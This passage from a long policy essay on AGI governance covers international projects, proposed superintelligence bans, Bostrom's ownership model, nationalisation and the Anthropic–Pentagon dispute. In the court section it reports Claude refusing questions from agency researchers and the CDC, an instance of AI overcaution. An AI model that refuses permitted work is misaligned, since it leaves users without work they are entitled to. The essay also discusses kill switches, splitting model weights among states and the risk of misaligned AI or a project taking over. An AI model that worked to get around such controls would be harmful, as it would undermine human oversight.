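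By owning part of each company, the government could give them a common interest even if they never met to coordinate. NetChoice, an advocacy group that opposes federal stakes in AI companies, argues that regulators would want to protect the government's investment in today's leading developers. A government that owned part of all of them would have less reason to welcome a newcomer or to encourage one developer to undercut another. Thierer would instead use broad taxes and general regulations, which let the public share the gains without making the government a shareholder.

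A president can still pressure companies in which the state has no stake, and their competition for his favour might help him. If one developer refused an improper request, another might accept it and take the contract. He would need only one developer with a good enough model to agree. The others could still expose the plan or help its targets defend themselves, but they would need to find out in time and have models nearly as good.

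## The case for an international project, and the case for none

A president who can pressure every AI company in his country could also command a national project. Some people therefore want several governments to own the most advanced AI together, so that no single government could use it against the others or against its own citizens. Others think nobody should build superintelligence, and that states should cooperate only to prevent it.

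### Why share control among states

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues for a project shared by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Each member would worry that another might use the AI to dominate it, so each would demand checks before joining. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

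Suppose one democratic leader in ten would seize power if he could. A national project would then have a 10% chance of being under such a leader. In an international project where nine governments had equal votes and their leaders' ambitions were unrelated, the chance that a majority had such leaders would be below 0.1%. Both assumptions are probably too favorable to the international project, because authoritarian movements often rise in several countries at once and the United States is unlikely to accept the same vote as New Zealand.

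Sharing could also calm the states outside the project. A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence alone has strong reasons to steal the rival's model weights, threaten its data centres, or neglect safety to catch up. MacAskill would give outsiders part of the gains so that they have something to lose. By pooling money and chips, members might gain a long enough lead to pause for a few months while AI is improving itself. He holds these views tentatively and describes his note as close to work in progress.

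Four plans show how much such projects could differ. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one laboratory for the whole world. MacAskill proposes a commercial consortium led by the United States. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for a European institution. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo, suggests a partnership of middle powers, which have good researchers but cannot afford to stay at the frontier alone.

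| Plan | Purpose | Members | Could others do frontier development? | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Make advanced AI safe before making it more capable | Any state that signs the treaty | No | No voting rule |
| MacAskill's consortium | Build AGI, then superintelligence, with time to slow down | Nine founding states; others may buy shares | Members only with its approval; outsiders that try lose AI trade | Votes follow shares; two thirds for major decisions |
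| CERN for AI | Trustworthy AI and a stronger European industry | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Yes | Votes partly follow investment; supermajority for major decisions |
| Middle-power partnership | Frontier models that free members from dependence on the US and China | Middle powers | Yes | No voting rule; appointed leaders under state oversight |

### One laboratory for the world

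Hausenloy and colleagues propose MAGIC, a single guarded facility, perhaps in Singapore, that would be the only place where advanced AI could legally be trained. Member states would order cloud companies to block any outside training run above 10^24 operations, and would later track AI chips and refuse to export them to states that hadn't joined. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue. The cap was strict even in 2023, since GPT-4 had taken about 10^25 operations, according to Juijn, Pataki and colleagues in *CERN for AI*.

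The laboratory would first try to build models that match existing ones and that its staff could prove safe. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable ones, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal from the same month, would also make MAGIC the only AGI project, and would allow innovation once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

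The MAGIC plan doesn't say how members would vote on when the laboratory could go further. That is a serious omission, because this decision would be the greatest power in the project. If every member had a veto, one frightened or obstructive government could stop the work indefinitely. If a few large states could decide, everyone else would have given up their own AI to let those states build it.

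### A consortium led by the United States

MacAskill bases his proposal on what the United States might accept. His model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium, in which the United States began with a majority. The founders would be the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip industry, to make it easier for China to join later.

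The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that obeyed the project's rules on training would receive another 10% whether or not they joined, half of it divided equally and half by population. New members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would vote.

American votes would therefore be enough for most decisions. Major decisions, including which company to hire, what values to give the AI, and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). MacAskill attaches a draft treaty in plain English, but it leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement.

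He adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require at least six governments.

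An existing company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the AGI under contract, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than it could otherwise manage. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks losing that time would be worth it for a project that could stop when it needed to, but it would not be worth it if the project then failed to stop.

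Members could still train ordinary models. To train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's cap, they would need permission and would have to let inspectors verify that the model could not automate much AI research. MacAskill focuses on automating AI research because it could start runaway improvement in AI.

It is less obvious why the United States would share a project it could run alone. MacAskill lists shared costs, access to foreign researchers and a first claim on scarce chips as benefits. The other founding countries could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. He concedes that many such threats look unlikely now, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is near. The threats might not need to be very convincing, since the United States would give up so little under his proposal.

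### Two plans for a new competitor

The European and middle-power plans would add a publicly owned competitor to the American and Chinese projects without stopping anyone else from building AGI. They are therefore closer to Davidson and Hadshar than to MAGIC on how many projects there should be.

Their main worry is dependence. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A country that rents foreign AI risks losing its data, or losing access to the AI in a dispute. If it uses less AI to avoid these risks, its economy and army may fall behind.

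Both plans face a problem of scale. Juijn and colleagues put the cost of the European institution at €30–35 billion over three years, most of it for data centres. That is about a twentieth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, but warn that their method is unreliable. They note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion as early as 2026. They hope new research ideas will make up some of the difference.

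They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the count includes people who left those countries long ago for jobs in California, so it gives an upper limit on how many could go home but little evidence of how many would.

A new competitor would matter most if the American companies merged, because their nearest rival would then be months behind. A middle-power project that reached the frontier could keep selling good models to everyone else, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that its members would find it hard to agree to withhold them because their interests differ. But a project that stayed a year behind could do little of this, and one that caught up would be another place where a misaligned system might emerge.

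### Objections and replies

The most common objection to an international project is that committees are slow. MacAskill says such a project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that it might fall behind its competitors or make the kind of mistake that leads to AI takeover. The European experience is mixed. Petropoulos and colleagues want to use the legal form of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. EuroHPC began work ten months after it was proposed, but then had such trouble hiring specialists that it had only 36 staff by the auditors' report for 2023.

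Three of the plans solve this by leaving daily decisions to a few people. (MAGIC's supporters want slowness, at least for training larger models.) In the European plan, national politicians would sit on the board and set strategy, but an executive director would run everything else and could choose and dismiss the other directors. In MacAskill's, the United States would decide, because it would hold a majority of the votes. These arrangements make a project faster by concentrating some of the power that the members had agreed to share, so a lot depends on which decisions count as major. MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include whether to delay the next training run after an ambiguous test. A general safety policy would need two thirds of the votes, but the United States could decide on the delay if the policy didn't settle it.

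More members also mean more officials to bribe and more networks to hack. The plans that address this risk all restrict who sees the sensitive work. Petropoulos and colleagues would admit only full members to the most sensitive models, and could suspend or expel a member that leaked technology. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the ban but only a few take part in the research. MAGIC's scientists would accept constant monitoring and could go to prison for disclosing secrets.

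Dividing the model's weights, as MacAskill proposes, would protect stored copies better than copies in use, because the chips that run a model need its weights in a usable form. Restricting access also creates a political problem, because most members would have to trust an inner group of states about what the AI could do, much as citizens would have to trust a secretive national project.

Some countries would be left out altogether. MacAskill calls his list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks nothing broader may be feasible. Poor countries would receive some shares, but only countries that had contributed more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. China could join on the same terms as other newcomers, giving up independent frontier training for a minority stake in an organisation under American control. It would probably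 refuse unless it believed it was losing the race.

A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill thinks it is less feasible, because the Security Council could block it and democracies would have to concede more to authoritarian states. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together and leave it open to every country, but they don't discuss whether either of the two would agree.

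The largest worry is that a successful project might end up governing the world. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. If AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to reach AGI might soon have more economic and military power than all the states outside it. Those states would remain formally independent, but they would have to follow the project's decisions on anything important.

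Forethought replies that this could happen to whoever builds AGI first, so it would be better for a coalition of democracies to do so, under arrangements that everyone knows are temporary. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. This is a good argument against a purely American project, but a weaker one against several competing projects, since none of them could rule the world while the others were close behind. The promises would also be hardest to enforce once the project was strong enough to break them.

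### Nobody should build it

Andrea Miotti helped to design MAGIC, whose aim in 2023 was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on states to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. MAGIC already required a ban on everyone except one laboratory, so the new position mostly removes that exception.

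If the scientists at a shared laboratory can't control a superintelligence, it makes little difference that a treaty body owns it. If they can, a few officials will have a power that nobody has had before. A ban avoids both outcomes as long as it holds. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, warns of both dangers in a statement about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

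On this view, states need an inspectorate to find large data centres, check what companies are training and shut down forbidden work. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An inspectorate would own no powerful AI, so capturing it would give someone less power than capturing MAGIC. Inspectors could still ignore violations by their friends. If they ignored a secret programme run by their own government, the ban would protect that government's monopoly.

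### The Sanders and Casar bills

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both bills would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The Standard reports that they would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The House bill's pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the new secretary would adjust every year. GPT-4 used about that much, so the pause would cover practically every current frontier model. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen.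 Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

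The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. The version they introduced covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched skilled workers might therefore be legal, if the department approved it and it was not dangerous in other ways.

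The department would be part of the executive branch, so the bills would give the president a good deal of power over AI. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty. One who disliked the ban could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules. The secretary could also raise the computing threshold by any amount, unless Congress set a limit.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a cap on computing power has to fall over time to keep working, because better methods will let developers build the same capabilities with less. Inspectors might start by watching a few dozen large data centres, but they would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, owned by more people. Enforcing a ban might eventually require very intrusive surveillance.

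The bills have some support inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The newspaper considered the bills unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to put the ban and the pause at the top of their agenda on day one. But the bills expire with this Congress in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could also veto them, and his executive order rules out mandatory licences for new models.

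An American ban would also do little if China carried on. The bills would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects elsewhere. In one respect, such an agreement would be simpler than a joint project, because rivals would not have to decide who would own the system, who would vote and who would hold the keys. But MacAskill's consortium would give states shares and access to AI in return for staying out of the race. A ban would offer them only safety from superintelligence, which is worth little to a government that doubts the danger or thinks it can cheat undetected.

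## Government or company control

Unless a ban stops all work on advanced AI, somebody has to control the companies that do it. Bostrom would leave control with their shareholders, under government rules. Others think a technology this dangerous should belong to the public. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought over whether a company may limit what the military does with its AI, which is a smaller version of the same question.

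### Bostrom's open global investment model

The first of the five elements in Bostrom's model is wide ownership. People and governments everywhere could buy shares in the leading AI company or companies, and even a rival state might own up to a fifth of one. He hopes that shareholders would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He also expects powerful American shareholders to resist any attempt by their government to seize the company.

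The second element is protection against such a seizure. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Because governments can break promises, the company would also keep some data centres and model weights abroad, and foreign states might get a way to switch off the American data centres. For example, nine states might regularly send coded messages to the data centres, which would stop running unless they received messages from at least four. Stopping them would then take at least six states withholding their messages together.

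Third, the company would govern itself more strictly than most corporations. Its board would meet more often and have its own resources for internal oversight. Ideally, charities would own a large block of shares. The company could also register as a public benefit corporation, which gives directors more freedom to put a stated public purpose ahead of profit.

Fourth, the host government would regulate the company. It could forbid a product, or halt work on stronger AI systems until the company met safety standards. Bostrom expects written regulations to be too slow if AI starts improving quickly, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials working inside the company. The fifth element is agreements between states, from common safety standards to non-aggression pacts, but the model can start without them.

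When time is short, Bostrom prefers this model, mainly because it could start at once. Company and property law already exist, and private investors supply the money. A Manhattan-style programme would need vast public funds, and the companies would probably resist it. A CERN-like laboratory would have the same problems, and it would also have to keep secrets while employing staff from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection.

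A consortium like Intelsat is closest to his own scheme, since it sells a service and gives investors votes. But it needs a treaty, and it has no private owners who would lose money if the United States seized it. He admits that other countries might find a consortium more legitimate and get a better deal on tax, because an American company would pay most of its tax in the United States. None of these models would stop rival projects by itself. For example, the Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite system to compete with Intelsat.

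Bostrom also thinks his model would be fairer to the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and about 0.96 for a national project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so the comparison is a weak argument for either arrangement.

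Anthropic has since moved closer to the model. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so it raised only about 5% of its value.

### Early owners and small shareholders

Bostrom's model would make the founders and early investors of AI companies extremely rich if AGI is as valuable as he thinks it might be. Some critics believe those people have endangered everyone by building AI at all, and see no reason to reward them for it. A government could tax their gains heavily without abandoning the model. But under the model it would have promised investors not to impose special punitive taxes, so it could not tax AI fortunes much more heavily than other fortunes of the same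 size.

Ordinary shareholders would have little say if the founders held the thousand-vote shares in Bostrom's example. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders own one share with 1,000 votes, and everyone else owns the other 99, which have one vote each. The founders would cast 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91%. A country that owned 20 of the ordinary shares would cast less than 2%.

Even where every share has one vote, most people invest through funds, whose managers do the voting. Bostrom cites an estimate that three firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares this to electing representatives, but an investor who dislikes how a fund votes can usually only take their money out, which does not replace the fund's managers.

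Wide ownership of an AGI company might work against safety. Bostrom wants influential shareholders to defend the company against confiscation, but those shareholders would also lose money if a regulator halted training for a year. The more pensions depended on the company's share price, the harder it would be for politicians to order the halt.

### The case for public ownership

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the US government should take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. (Bruce Schneier is a well-known writer on computer security.) They doubt that the companies can stay profitable, because a frontier model loses its value within months and open and Chinese competitors give away models that are nearly as good. But they think the public should keep the companies if they fail,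 because the companies employ talented people and make widely used products.

The proposal would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners, and regulators would control their charges, as they do for water and electricity. The models could then be open to public inspection and free of advertisers' influence. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

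Schneier and Sanders's proposal is not really a plan for a national AGI project. They call the goal of replacing humans with AGI fanciful and antisocial, and want to limit the computing power used for training. Their proposal also depends on a crash that hasn't happened, at least for Anthropic. If it did happen, researchers could refuse the pay cut and join a surviving private laboratory. Public ownership would also give the models to whoever was in office, which in 2026 would mean President Trump. One reader of Schneier's blog asked whether he had looked at what the current administration was doing.

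Ackerman would nationalise the AI companies without waiting for a crash. He thinks nobody outside them can tell whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and that the public should not have to trust them. Some of his readers had in mind the French nationalisations of the 1980s, when the state paid the owners huge sums, but he would pay them nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and says the government could use the Defense Production Act to do it.

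### What nationalisation can mean

The Act, a Korean War law, lets the government make companies accept defence contracts. In Bostrom's summary, the government can also use it to make companies disclose what they can produce and fill government orders first, and in extreme cases to control prices. None of this transfers ownership, so Ackerman would need another law to take the companies. The Constitution would also be an obstacle, because it requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property.

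Full ownership gives the state the most power. The state can appoint the managers, decide what they build and keep the profits. Ownership also makes the government responsible for the company's mistakes and gives officials a reason to hide them.

A passive equity stake gives the government money but little control. Press reports in 2026 mentioned a 5% federal stake in OpenAI. Dividends from a stake of that size could go into a public wealth fund, but the government could not use it to outvote the other owners or stop a model's release. Special rights, like those the government has in U.S. Steel, would give it more control.

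A government can also control a company through contracts and legal orders without owning any of it. Bostrom points out that the Pentagon controls arms manufacturers this way. The Pentagon is their main customer, its employees monitor work inside their factories, and it decides who gets security clearances. This is probably the easiest form of nationalisation to begin, because officials can use powers they already have.

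Some company leaders expect the state to go further. Altman has said that AGI might be better as a government project. In March 2026, Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned technology companies that the state would end up nationalising their technology if they took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military.

### The dispute over Claude

When Karp spoke, Anthropic had just refused a demand from the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War). American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

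In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own. On surveillance, it argued that AI could do things existing law had not anticipated, so a use might be legal but still dangerous. The department said it wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used.

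Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said he would not let a supplier veto the department's decisions. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

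Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. He made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. The Act plainly lets the government require a company to put the Pentagon ahead of other customers. It is much less clear whether the government can use the Act to make a company sell a product on terms the company has always refused, or retrain a model to do something new.

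### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The government had justified the designations only with a four-page memorandum, and had since abandoned its main claim, that Anthropic could still access Claude after installing it on military systems. The judge also noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it. The department had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

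The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person". The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. It also excused the department for skipping steps the law requires before a designation.

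The majority's evidence was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's refusals to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The California order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. But the appeals court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and an army can reasonably worry about software that might refuse an order in battle. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

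On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief supporting the company. They warned that any administration could now punish a company that "falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

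*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November not to rehear Anthropic's case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the broader ban remains blocked, but the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts.

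### How much each side could stop

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but they gave it little power over the military because they were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) says that by September the department was close to moving all its classified work to other companies' models.

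The refusal made the demand public. A private company could turn down a contract, explain why in the press and sue, and the lawsuit made the government hand over its emails and memorandum. The director of a laboratory inside the Defense Department could resign or complain to Congress, but would have no contract to refuse.

OpenAI says its contracts contain similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that these rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. It may have objected mostly to Anthropic's public defiance, as the California judge found, or OpenAI's wording may leave more decisions to the military. Either way, two companies asking for similar limits probably restrained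 the department more than one could have.

Bostrom thinks private ownership under government rules creates a kind of dual veto, because both the company and the government have real power over what happens. Anthropic's veto covered only Claude, and the department could go to another supplier. If there were only one AGI company, its refusal would leave the military with no substitute. But the government would then have a much stronger reason to seize the company, which would make the veto harder to keep.

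The government did worse as a check on Anthropic. The designation cost the company business, worth billions of dollars by its own estimate, but did not make its AI safer. Anthropic kept training stronger models and sold shares to the public. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, while discussing how it might use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. It had acted as an angry customer, although it is also supposed to be the regulator. A company that fears losing its contracts may hesitate to tell that regulator what its models can't safely do. The 17 former officials similarly argued that no company can promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation.

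### Presidents and chief executives

Voters can remove a US president every four years, and Congress can impeach one sooner. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive overnight, but a founder who owns enough shares carrying a thousand votes each can replace the board. Staff and investors can also overrule a board, as they did when Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023. Foreigners can't vote for the president or the chief executive, though under Bostrom's scheme they could buy shares in the company.

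The Constitution forbids the government from punishing people for what they say, or depriving them of liberty or property without a fair process. Judge Lin found that the government had broken both rules, the second by restricting Anthropic's liberty without first giving it a hearing. A company has no such duties to the public. It can refuse a customer for criticising it, and its directors answer mainly to shareholders. Public benefit status lets directors consider a wider range of interests, and Bostrom notes that foreign governments could sue such a company for neglecting its mission, but an American court would decide the case.

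A listed company has to publish its accounts and main risks, and the law protects some employees who report wrongdoing. Bostrom gives disclosure as one reason AI companies had stayed private, since competitors can read the same documents. To address this, he suggests exemptions from American securities rules, or even a listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimize disclosure. Either change would remove one of the better arguments for his own model. Governments also publish a great deal, but they can classify whatever they consider sensitive, which would probably include all of a national AGI project.

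Governments and companies differ most in their access to force. President Trump commands soldiers and prosecutors, and could order every agency to drop Anthropic with a single post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could only refuse and then ask the government's own courts for help. A company with superintelligence might be stronger, because it could have cyberweapons and strategic advice that no army could match. Until then, private ownership at least keeps the AI and the army under different people, whereas nationalisation would put both under the president.

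## Would one project slow the race and prevent theft?

Putting the most advanced AI and the army under one president might still be worth the danger if a single project made AI much safer. Supporters think it would, because American companies would stop racing each other and their models would be harder for China to steal. Both claims depend partly on how China responds.

### A model of the race

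*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

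A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, but by e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

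When enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. Reducing enmity has the same effect as extending the lead. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, a leader who was 0.3 ahead could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams are usually safer because the leading team is further ahead of the second on average. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 86% with six teams and 67% with two. They therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

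They don't model a merger that strengthens the leader, which is what supporters of a national project hope for. If merging the American companies widened their lead over China from 0.3 to 0.8, the danger would fall from 70% to 20%. But if China then merged its own developers and cut the lead back to 0.3, the danger would return to 70%, and both countries would have concentrated power without becoming safer.

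The leader in the model also spends its whole lead on precautions, which a real project might not do. If the leader used only half of a 0.8 lead, the chance of disaster would be 60%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to spend some of America's lead on safety. They point out that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

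### Racing between American companies

In the model, every team has the same enmity toward every other, but an American company would probably rather lose to another American company than to China. The same reasoning works if enmities differ. The leader then has a separate safety limit of Δ/e for each rival, and it can be only as safe as the lowest limit allows.

Suppose an American competitor is 0.1 behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.2. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.5 without tempting that competitor to overtake. But a Chinese rival 0.3 behind, with an enmity of 1, would limit the leader's safety level to 0.3. Merging the two American companies would not raise that level, because the Chinese rival would still be there. If the enmity between the American companies were also 1, the domestic competitor would limit the safety level to 0.1. A merger would then raise it to 0.3,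 cutting the danger from 90% to 70%.

The benefit of merging depends on how hard the companies compete. When several company heads endorsed the call to "pace the frontier" in September 2026, they suggested that they would slow down if the others did. The release schedule doesn't show a slowdown yet, since their three companies all released new models in November. But those models were probably well advanced by September, and a company can pause a dangerous training run without delaying its next product.

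Forethought thinks regulation could reduce racing between Western companies without a merger. Competition can also encourage safety. Companies watch each other for misconduct, and they have reason to publish safety research to look more responsible and to make safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merged project would lose some of these benefits, and its internal teams might still race each other.

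But the race with other countries also makes it harder to regulate AI at home. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation already object that it would make America lose ground to its competitors. A president who wouldn't restrain several companies for that reason might not restrain his own project either.

### How China might respond

A bigger lead over China could let the United States slow down later, when AI is close to superintelligence, so speeding up now could reduce racing overall. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the existing chips would gain about a year, which gives a rough idea of how much extra time there might be.

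Forethought lists several ways to lose that year. China might merge its own developers, try harder to steal American models, or slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The project might also become more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had merged the industry to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder, even with a longer lead. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that the merger would make racing with China worse. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond or if the American merger goes surprisingly well.

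Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China has about a fifth of America's AI computing power, but China might fall no further behind if both countries merged their AI projects. If the largest developer in each country has a quarter of its country's chips, the American developer has five times as much computing power as the Chinese one. Combining all the chips within each country would give each national project four times as much computing power as its largest developer had, so the ratio would stay at five to one.

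It isn't clear that China is racing to AGI now. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to boost many industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. It names two exceptions who talk about AGI, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu.

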